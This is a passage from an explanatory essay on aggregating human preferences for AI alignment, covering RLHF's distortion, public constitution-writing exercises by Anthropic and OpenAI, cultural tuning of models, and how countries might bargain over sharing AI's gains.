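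The Borda count can also go against a majority. In the committee of five, C won after two members moved R into second place, though three of the five still preferred E. If those three cared much more than the other two, E would also have been better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons in which people simply pick the answer they prefer, however many comparisons it has. A student who slightly dislikes an answer counts as much as one who cannot afford college without it. People who know how the company will use their choices may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as the two committee members did.

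The same researchers tested a partial remedy on a dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary scoring model trained on all the data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements.

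They then built a scoring model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The share of harmful answers dropped to 13 per cent, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. But this method also involves a choice about values, because it gives the people who most dislike an answer something close to a veto.

### How far the result can fall short

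Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make the more hopeful assumption that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when they like the two almost equally. How often an answer wins therefore gives some information about how strongly people prefer it. They measure the welfare a method still loses with its distortion, which is the highest average welfare available divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case.

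Suppose users rate answers from 0 to 1, and pick the better of two answers 62 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.1 more to them, and 99 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more. A fifth of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A's average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. Yet A wins about half of its comparisons:

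*0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%*

The company's data look like indifference. The minority cares ten times as much, but it cannot pick A much more than 99 per cent of the time, so the data don't capture most of its extra intensity. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can do better than guess which answer is A. When there are many answers, the guess will usually be wrong and deliver about 40 per cent of the achievable welfare.

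Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss gets worse the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer. They describe this reliability by a number β, which is 5 in the example. When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

*(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)*

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, which an alternative called Nash learning achieves. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, so it is a version of maximal lotteries. The only guarantee the paper proves for RLHF is the square of the same expression, about 6.4.

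That guarantee disappears when training must not move the chatbot too far from the original model, a restriction that companies normally impose. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or have no limit at all, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. The scores fit the comparisons people made most often, and they may be badly wrong about two answers that people rarely compared with each other. If the restriction leaves the chatbot to choose mainly between those two, it can choose the wrong one. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of 2.5 under the same restriction.

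These are worst cases, not measurements of any chatbot in use. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the dispute is still open. Companies could also learn more by asking each person several questions and linking that person's answers, which would show that the same few people keep choosing A.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a guarantee for a whole population does not necessarily hold for the groups within it. In the paper's example, the option that is best on average would give four fifths of users no benefit.

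### People or states

Every rule so far starts with a list of people whose preferences count. In preference learning, that list often consists of the contractors a company pays to compare answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that if these contractors do not represent society, the chatbot follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

A representative sample would solve this only if everyone agreed which society it should represent. A national vote on AI, for example, leaves out workers abroad whose jobs depend on the result.

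A voting rule for several countries must also specify whether to count people or states. Suppose three countries must jointly choose whether to enable or restrict AI. Country A has 90 million adults, 80 per cent of whom want to enable it. Countries B and C have 10 million adults each, and in both countries 60 per cent want to restrict it.

| Millions of adults | Enable | Restrict | Country's vote |
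|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 18 | Enable |
| B | 4 | 6 | Restrict |
| C | 4 | 6 | Restrict |
| Total | 80 | 30 | Restrict, by 2 to 1 |

A policy of enabling AI wins with 73 per cent of the vote if each person has one vote, but a policy of restricting it wins if each state has one vote.

People in A could complain that the 12 million people who make up the majorities in B and C have overruled 80 million. If the rule counted people instead, those in B and C could complain that A would in effect govern them, because enabling AI would win by 72 million to 38 million even if everyone in B and C voted to restrict it. People who think that each person matters equally, wherever they live, will probably want to count people, while those who think that each country has a right to run its own affairs will want to count states, as the United Nations General Assembly does, or to let the countries bargain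 instead of voting.

The three countries could try to settle this by voting on which rule to use. If everyone supports the rule that favours their own country, counting people wins by 90 million to 20 million when each person has one vote, but counting states wins by two to one when each state has one vote.

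## What have attempts to collect public values for AI produced?

Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have repeatedly asked the public how AI should behave. The answers have changed a few of the rules chatbots follow, but the companies decided which answers to use. Most of the questions were about how a chatbot should talk to people, and very few were about jobs, incomes or who should receive the gains from AI.

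A voting rule takes people's preferences as they are, while a deliberative exercise gives members of the public a chance to change their minds by learning about a question and exchanging reasons before they state their views. Most projects so far fall somewhere between the two, because participants gave opinions but had little or no chance to talk to one another.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

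Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of principles. An AI model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the company uses these choices in training. The method needs fewer human judgements than ordinary preference learning, but somebody has to write the principles, and at first Anthropic's employees wrote them.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment in which the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write a constitution. They recruited about 1,000 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They accepted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because others in a trial run had submitted confused statements. The sample therefore left out people who knew little about AI, although AI may affect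 their lives just as much.

Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. It also removed a demand to restrict AI use by people with a criminal record. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people can disagree with such decisions.

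Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how the organisers chose among the remaining statements. Polis divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement then received a score:

*Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 98 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B agree with a statement, about 81 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.39. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74. The organisers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, so they would have kept only the second.

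Huang and colleagues chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They acknowledge that there was no true threshold. A higher threshold would have left a shorter list with stronger support.

Participants seemed to agree about a great deal. On the median statement, the larger side led by about 75 percentage points. But many statements, such as "AI should be respectful", were easy to support.

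The scoring rule protects a smaller group from being outvoted, but it also drops the questions on which the groups disagree. One statement left out of the public constitution would have had AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have had it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The company that trains the model therefore has to settle this question, intentionally or not. People face a similar choice when they decide whether to restrict automation to protect jobs.

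### What the public constitution changed

The public's document had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the ideas in the two overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

To test the effect of the public constitution, Anthropic trained one small model on it and another, otherwise identical, on the company's own constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with one of the largest improvements on disability. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful, but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless.

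Surprisingly, the model that followed the public's principles answered questions from US opinion polls slightly less like real Americans. Its score for matching their views was two to three percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion, as one might expect from a model told to be impartial. If so, the model was to some extent doing what the public had asked by not repeating their political views.

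The researchers had no way to measure directly how well either model followed its constitution, so they wrote prompts they thought would bring out the differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, for example, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. Such examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose the prompts after reading both constitutions.

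Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it later called a likely mistake. Some of the public's principles may have had little effect because few of the prompts were relevant to them.

The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. The company added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, in which it tries to explain why Claude should behave in certain ways, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

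Anthropic treats Claude's new constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so it matters who can amend it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says it is too early to make amendments difficult, but complains that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of them.

### The company has the last word

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to read English. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking.

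An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness but lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure may exaggerate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Where the Model Spec was vague, the model may have chosen the answers people tend to like rather than those the document requires.

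OpenAI's researchers and its AI models both looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes. The researchers inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the models missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The adopted changes included new guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it does not know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

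The company had a reasonable argument for reviewing the results, because participants judged one conversation at a time. A participant may see no harm in a chatbot writing a persuasive political message for one user, but the company also has to consider what would happen if a campaign ordered a million. However, a company could use the same argument to reject any result that would cost it money, and participants have no way to appeal.

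In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. An independent panel could instead review proposals for the same risks and publish its reasons. OpenAI has at least released its data, so outsiders can compare what participants wanted with what the company did. It says it is still investing in collective alignment and calls the 2025 exercise a first step.

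### Statements a group can accept

Participants in Anthropic's exercise could vote on one another's statements but not argue about them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tried to get closer to a real discussion in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people can reach agreement through fair discussion.

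Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them and uses a simulated election to choose one. The members then criticise that draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write the next version.

In all, 5,734 people took part. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' views were often closer together afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found similar results with a representative sample of the UK population.

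The human mediators in this comparison were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that is based on a mistake. Participants discussed real political questions, such as immigration and the minimum wage, but no government had agreed to act on their conclusions.

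The system still relies on a voting rule, but it can write new options as well as choose between existing ones. In the parliament whose three blocs kept cycling between enabling AI, compensating the losers and restricting AI, a good drafter might find a fourth plan that all three can accept. It might also write that "AI should serve workers and the economy", which each bloc could accept because it doesn't commit them to any policy.

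### Shared words with different meanings

Even one popular word can hide this kind of disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI model how to behave. The answers were a few sentences long and came from the existing PRISM dataset. One researcher read them all and classified the values they mentioned.

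Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49 per cent of people. No other value reached 25 per cent. But when people explained what they meant by truth, they described different things. The table applies their definitions to a question about jobs:

| What people wanted | How a chatbot might answer "Will AI destroy jobs?" |
|---|---|
| Accurate facts | Give the correct employment figures |
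| All sides | Present both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts |
| Reliable sources | Report what most economists think, with references |
| Scientific methods | Rely on peer-reviewed studies |
| Unpopular truths | Include claims that experts reject or many people dislike |

A chatbot could satisfy several of these requests in one answer by giving accurate figures, citing good sources and saying where economists disagree. People who asked for sources may not have objected to hearing both sides. The serious conflict arises when experts reject a claim that some users believe is true and being suppressed. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed correct answers as propaganda.

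Some other requests contradicted each other. About 15 per cent of people mentioned how human an AI system should seem. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it to be human-like and 33 per cent did not. About 11 per cent mentioned guardrails, the limits that stop a chatbot from producing harmful content, and 23 per cent of this group opposed them. A second coder who classified a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first, so these percentages are approximate.

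Many people also wanted rules with exceptions. One person said that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that ordinary preference learning cannot capture such instructions, because it records only which of two answers people prefer, not why or when they prefer it.

People may not choose the answers that best fit their own values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two conversations the user chose the answer with the most errors. Training a chatbot on many such choices could make it less truthful, even though users wanted it to be more truthful.

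What people say and what they choose can therefore mislead in different ways. OpenAI's exercise partly addressed this by asking people to rank actual answers and explain their rankings. But OpenAI focused on the preferences its participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

### Asking a company's own customers

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Claude asked the questions, adapted them to each person's answers and later sorted the answers into categories. No team of human interviewers could have done this so quickly, but Claude, as Anthropic's own product, may not be well suited to finding out what people dislike about it.

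About 19 per cent of participants mainly wanted AI to handle routine tasks so that they could do more valuable work. Another 11 per cent wanted more time for family and leisure, and 10 per cent wanted financial independence. Some people first mentioned productivity but gave a different reason when Claude asked what being more productive would allow them to do. One person in Colombia was pleased to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A survey that recorded only the first answer would have counted this person as wanting to work faster.

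The answers show the same division between people who want better work and people who want less of it. Anthropic estimates that about a quarter of the hopes were to do better or more fulfilling work, and roughly a third were for more time, money or mental energy for life outside work.

About 22 per cent of participants worried about jobs and the economy, and this worry predicted their overall attitude to AI better than any other concern did. Among independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and people with side businesses, 47 per cent described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14 per cent of employees of institutions. The two groups may therefore have different interests in AI policy.

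All the participants were Claude users, who had presumably found AI useful enough to try it. The interview also asked about their hopes before their fears. Such a sample may differ from the wider public. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who did not use AI at all.

The survey showed people a list of possible harms, while interviewees had to bring up the subject themselves. This may explain much of the difference between the survey's overall figure of 64 per cent and the 22 per cent in the interviews, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Interviewing 80,000 people makes the 22 per cent more precise, but doesn't make it representative of people who have never used Claude.

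Anthropic says the interviews will inform how it builds Claude, and that it will next study how Claude affects users' wellbeing. It had set out a rule for turning answers into decisions for the public constitution, but did not do so for the interviews. Participants cannot tell whether a later change to Claude came from what they said.

### Tuning a model to each country

A company could adjust its model to the values of each country instead of looking for rules that suit everyone. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCA, a method for doing this without retraining the model. DISCA relies on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs.

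DISCA uses the survey to write four profiles for each country: a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the country as a whole. The model answers each question once without a profile and once with each of the four. DISCA measures how strongly the model favours each possible answer and moves the final answer towards the average of those given with the profiles. It also takes into account its earlier answers for that country, so that one unusual result has less effect.

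An average can hide strong objections. Suppose three profiles lean towards an answer with a strength of 1 and the fourth leans against it with a strength of 2. The average is still 0.25 in favour, although one age group may strongly oppose the answer. DISCA therefore counts a loss to one profile more heavily than an equal gain to another, and makes only a small adjustment when the results are unstable.

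Dao-Sy and colleagues tested DISCA on seven AI models, using crash dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment. They measured the distance between each model's preferences and those expressed by people in 20 countries, where zero is a perfect match. DISCA reduced the average distance by 10 to 24 per cent for six of the models and by 3 per cent for the smallest. In the best case, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346.

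However, much of this improvement may have little to do with the particular country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave one model the profiles of the wrong country, the distance increased by at most 0.003, whereas DISCA had reduced it by about 0.07 or more. With a larger model, the wrong profiles increased it by about 0.02. The improvement is partly due to less extreme answers scoring better on the measure. Averaging several profiles makes a model more moderate, which can bring it closer to people in many countries at once.

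On average, removing the step meant to protect individual profiles slightly improved the match for all seven models. By DISCA's own scoring, at least one profile was left worse off in more than half the dilemmas on the two models with full records available.

Those profiles leave out most of the disagreement within a country. They distinguish people by age, but not by religion, region or political views. Since most of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, a model tuned to the average Indian or the average American will often be wrong about the values of the person using it. Dao-Sy and colleagues call country "a coarse proxy for culture" and say a system should use a person's own stated preferences when it can.

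Even a perfect match with public values would not justify using the result. If most people in a country thought men should have priority when jobs are scarce, a hiring assistant tuned to their values would discriminate against women. Dao-Sy and colleagues say DISCA should not make hiring decisions about individuals, and that agreement with a majority does not show that the majority ought to decide.

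People may not want AI to be tuned to answer moral questions as they would. The Americans who helped write Anthropic's public constitution asked for impartiality, and the resulting model matched American opinions slightly less well. The best way to respect what people in a country want from AI may therefore be to ask them how it should behave.

### What the organisers did not ask

The organisers of all these projects had considerable control over the subject. Anthropic's 2023 exercise invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and OpenAI chose the prompts its participants saw. Polis let people add their own statements, which gave the organisers less control over the details. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 opening statements made much difference, because later voters mostly saw statements from other participants. But a proposal that AI companies pay displaced workers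 would still have fallen outside the question, because it is not a rule for a chatbot.

The PRISM answers have the same limit. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified only nine of the 1,500 as requests for an economic value. The question was about how an AI model should behave in a conversation, so the low count doesn't show that people care little about jobs or incomes.

The Collective Intelligence Project's eighth Global Dialogue is the main exception, because it asked people directly whether they preferred a society with guaranteed jobs or one with guaranteed incomes. Many of Anthropic's interviewees also brought up the economy. But neither exercise asked people to choose an economic policy that a government had promised to adopt.

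A chatbot's constitution would have limited influence over such policies anyway, because it affects how the bot treats customers, while the employer decides whether to keep its staff. A bank could still replace its call-centre staff with a voice bot that is polite, impartial, accessible to callers with disabilities and faithful to every principle in the public's constitution.

Governments could use the same methods to ask about the economy. Polis might show, for example, that people who want to preserve work and people who want to be free from it both support shorter hours. But if half the participants strongly opposed a tax on automation, it would score too low on consensus to make the final list, as the statements about liberty and the common good did, and the government would still have to decide whether to introduce it.

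## On what terms could countries with different values agree?

Even if every government knew what its citizens wanted from AI, those wants would differ between countries, and there is no world parliament to settle the differences by vote. Countries can still agree on rules without agreeing on values. They may support the same rule for different reasons, or each may give way on the issues it cares less about. But many countries that don't build AI may have little to bargain with.

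One question shows how the main proposals differ: how should the countries that build AI share the gains with those that do not?

### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that we should look for fair principles for AI instead of true ones. He thinks every major Western moral theory either has implications that strike people as plainly wrong in some situations or leaves too much open. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about values. Building AI on that theory anyway would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel thinks that with a powerful technology this could lead to domination.

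Each country could instead apply its own principles of justice to AI. Gabriel accepts this up to a point, but he denies that whoever governs a territory may use AI there as they like, because some societies support practices that harm or oppress people. Decent societies also come into conflict because they have different ideas of what is right. And AI may be hard to divide along national borders, much as the internet's basic design still matters in countries whose governments have tried to change how it works.

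Critics can reply that fairness is a contested value too. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a government committed to one-party or clerical rule may not share. A "fair" procedure would then impose liberal values on that government before any principles were chosen.

Such a government would still have to accept less under Gabriel's approach than under a complete moral theory. It would have to accept some rules for AI, but could keep its views on religion, family and how people should live. The critics are right that the approach is not neutral between all governments. Gabriel does not want it to be, since he favours limits on oppressive uses of AI even where most people in a country support those uses.

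### One rule, several reasons

Gabriel's first suggestion for finding fair principles is Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rules for different moral reasons. His best example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because they seem to promote welfare. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

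If countries applied this approach to the gains from AI, they might agree on a rule that no country's AI industry may leave people abroad without food, shelter or health care. A religious believer could support the rule as a duty to the poor, and a utilitarian could support it because a pound relieves more suffering in a poor country than in a rich one.

But such a rule doesn't settle who pays. If AI from three countries put a million people out of work in a fourth, the three could divide the cost according to their profits or the number of jobs each country's AI destroyed, or they could argue that the workers' own government should pay first. Gabriel sees a similar trade-off within human rights. Most countries accept duties not to harm people, but these give little guidance about what to do. Duties to provide people with goods and services give more guidance but have less support.

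Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Some people think fairness requires only that an AI system treat individuals without bias, while others think it also covers who gains and loses from the technology. Companies wrote more of the codes than any other group, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

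A vague consensus can still be useful if it rules something out. A government that has endorsed a right to health care will find it harder to claim that the collapse of a foreign health system is none of its business, though it can still argue about how much it owes.

### Choosing without knowing your country

In Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, people choose rules knowing how economies and societies work, but not their own wealth, talents, religion or moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this view would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, and applying it globally would mean that AI has to help the world's poorest people to count as aligned with human values.

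The veil of ignorance alone does not imply that rule. Suppose country A builds AI and country B, which has the same population, does not. Transfers from A to B shrink the total, as transfers within a country can.

| | Income per person in A | Income per person in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| A keeps its gains | 300 | 90 | 195 |
| A makes good B's losses | 285 | 100 | 192.5 |
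| A shares widely | 210 | 120 | 165 |

Choosing behind a veil of ignorance removes self-interest, but people can still disagree about risk. Someone who doesn't know which country she lives in, and wants the highest income on average, will let country A keep its gains. If she wants to be safe in the worst case, she will make A share widely. If she thinks an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, she will choose the option in between. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls Harsanyi's argument that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone, and maximises expected utility, will choose as a utilitarian and give no special priority to the worst-off.

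Rawls did not apply his rule for the worst-off between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a quieter, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second, because the second had made its own choice. He supported a duty to help societies too poor to sustain decent institutions, but only until they can.

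By analogy, a country that chose not to build AI has no claim on one that did. But many countries never had that choice, because they lack the capital, chips and electricity. Rawls's pastoral country also loses nothing when its neighbour industrialises, whereas B's income falls from 100 to 90. Someone who agrees with Rawls about his two countries could therefore still think that A owes B the 10 it lost.

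A more practical objection is that governments know which country they represent. One can still use the veil to test their arguments by asking A's negotiator whether she would accept her own proposal if she came from B. Real uncertainty can also partly replace the veil. Two countries that don't yet know which of them will lead in AI have reason to insure each other against losing, much as workers and innovators might have done.

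Neuman suggests that a large language model might reason more impartially than people can, because it has learned from writing by many kinds of people and has no class or nationality. He cautions that its training may over-represent some traditions, and that a moderate answer may conceal that people hold several incompatible views. Governments would also have reason to doubt the model's impartiality if a company from one of the negotiating countries had built it.

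### Settling the case and leaving the reason open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about general principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. For example, some people want to protect an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, and others because the species might yield a medicine. They can agree to protect it without deciding who is right.

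The ethics codes share the word "fairness", but their writers disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Under Sunstein's approach, countries instead agree on what to do in a particular case without having to agree on why. For example, country A might pay to retrain 50,000 call-centre workers in country B who lost their jobs to A's voice bots. B could regard the money as compensation for harm, while A could call it aid or an investment in a trading partner. If the agreement required A to admit that it owed the money, A might refuse for fear of similar claims from 50 other countries.

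However, an agreement that leaves out its reasons settles only the present case. If AI replaces B's translators the following year, B will cite the call-centre deal as a precedent, and A will reply that it was a gift. Sunstein recognised that such agreements give limited guidance for later cases, and AI may produce new cases faster than diplomats can settle them. But he also saw that they help the losing side, which gives up only one case and keeps its principle. A series of settlements can also create expectations over time, as court decisions do, even if nobody has agreed on a theory behind them.

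### Giving way on what matters less

Differences in moral views can make a deal possible, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade. His paper *Moral Trade* (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think this makes the world better, although neither has changed their mind about what matters.

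States could do the same with AI. Suppose state A most wants AI to be developed quickly, because it might cure diseases, while state B most wants the gains to be shared fairly. Each divides 10 points between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. A puts 8 on pace and 2 on sharing, and B puts 3 on pace and 7 on sharing. A state that gets its way on an issue receives all the points it put on that issue, and one that gets half its way receives half.

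| | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 |
| A decides pace, B decides sharing | 8 | 7 |
| A decides both | 10 | 0 |

If states A and B compromise on each issue separately, each gets 5 points. If A decides the pace of AI development and B decides how to share the gains, A gets 8 and B gets 7. Both do better with the second arrangement, so nobody has to decide how much one state's points count relative to the other's.

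The trade works because their priorities differ. If B also put 8 points on pace and 2 on sharing, but wanted the opposite of what A wanted, B would lose a point for every point A gained. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates this with two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from one with the other worshipper. Likewise, two governments that want above all to lead the world in AI may find little to trade with each other.

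Even opponents on a single issue can save the money they would spend fighting over it. Suppose A and B each plan to spend £10 million lobbying for opposite international rules, and each believes its own lobbying is twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the net effect to equal £5 million of its own lobbying with no opposition. If both also value vaccines, they could cancel the lobbying and spend the £20 million on vaccines instead. By Ord's reasoning, both should agree to this if each thinks £1 spent on vaccines is worth more than 25p spent on its own lobbying.

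Whether the countries trade depends on what each would have without a deal. The trade gives A 8 points and B 7. But if A's companies can already set the pace and keep the gains, A has 10 points without a deal and would lose 2 by trading. B would then have to add something worth more than 2 points to A, such as minerals or access to B's market. B should be willing to give up anything it values at less than 7 points, so there may be plenty of room for a deal.

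### What breaks the trade

Threats can make a country worse off than if it had never met its trading partner. Suppose A could flood B's economy with free labour-replacing software, in which case A would lose 1 point and B would lose 4. A doesn't want to do this but threatens to unless B accepts a smaller share of the gains. B might give up almost 4 of its 7 points to avoid it, leaving B with little more than 3, which is less than the 5 it would have had from splitting both issues.

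Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates, and doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. Governments would also argue about what counts as a threat. If country A stops selling chips to country B, A may say it is only declining to trade, while B, whose industry depends on those chips, may call it extortion.

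Another weakness is that B has to be able to check that A keeps its promises. B can easily count money, but suppose A also promised access to its best AI models. A could secretly supply weaker ones and keep an advantage worth 2 points. Ord suggests that the parties could inspect each other and end the deal if one of them cheats, or leave a deposit that they would lose by cheating. If inspectors would catch A only a quarter of the time, the deposit would have to be worth more to A than the 8 points it gets from the whole trade. The two states would also need someone they both trust to hold the deposit.

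MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could one day make contracts impossible to break. This would remove much of the problem, but not for countries that need an agreement before such systems exist.

Ord also points out that each side needs to know what the other would have done anyway. If A pays £5 billion into a fund for B but cuts its ordinary aid by £4 billion, B has gained only £1 billion. B could cheat too, by announcing a ban on foreign AI only so that A will pay it to back down. Inspectors can't discover what a government would have done without the agreement.

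The points in the example assume that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another, but a government may refuse to compromise on some values, such as what AI teaches children about religion, whatever it is offered in return. In experiments with Israelis and Palestinians published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found that offering people material benefits to compromise on something they held sacred made them more hostile to the deal. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Negotiators may therefore do better to leave such issues out of the trade, or to offer recognition instead of money.

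A bargain made in good faith can still fail if power shifts. Suppose A agreed to the trade because it needed B's minerals. Without the deal, it would have had to split both issues and settle for 5 points. Five years later, A finds another supplier and could get its way on both issues. It would now get 8 points by keeping the deal and 10 by leaving it. B can foresee this, so it may refuse to let A set the pace today in return for payments later, even though both would gain if A could commit itself to keeping the deal.

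Rawls called an agreement that lasts only while it suits both sides a modus vivendi. He thought an overlapping consensus would be more stable, because people support it on moral grounds and would keep to it even if they became stronger. In a moral trade between countries A and B, B can ask for its share early, for example as stock in A's AI companies, to reduce the risk that A later breaks the deal. But A's parliament could still tax that stock heavily or confiscate it.

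A deal that suits countries A and B may not suit anyone else. If the two agree on rapid development and split the profits, country C may lose jobs and receive nothing. Ord thinks moral trade would usually benefit outsiders too, provided people with many different views take part, but that condition is hard to meet when only a few countries build advanced AI.

### Local norms or a common floor

Countries could also agree to differ and let each community decide how AI should behave within it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues defend a version of this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. Instead, they treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people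 can live together.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through practical arrangements such as courts, legislatures and traffic laws, which people can obey without sharing the values behind them. Some people accept a judge's ruling out of respect for the court, and others out of habit or fear of punishment. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the AI systems they use, and users, companies and regulators to share authority over those systems.

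Doubts about convergence are reasonable. The forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing existential risk barely changed their views, even though they were arguing mainly about facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that better reasoning would bring people together. They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start in the same place and walk 10 metres in different directions are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart.

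Kazeev and Phan (2026) give a strong reason not to leave everything to local values. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue that many widely held values harm the people who live with them. They cite survey data in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through personal connections is common. In Europe, 68 per cent agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI model adapted to such customs might help people arrange bribes, and so make corruption harder to escape.

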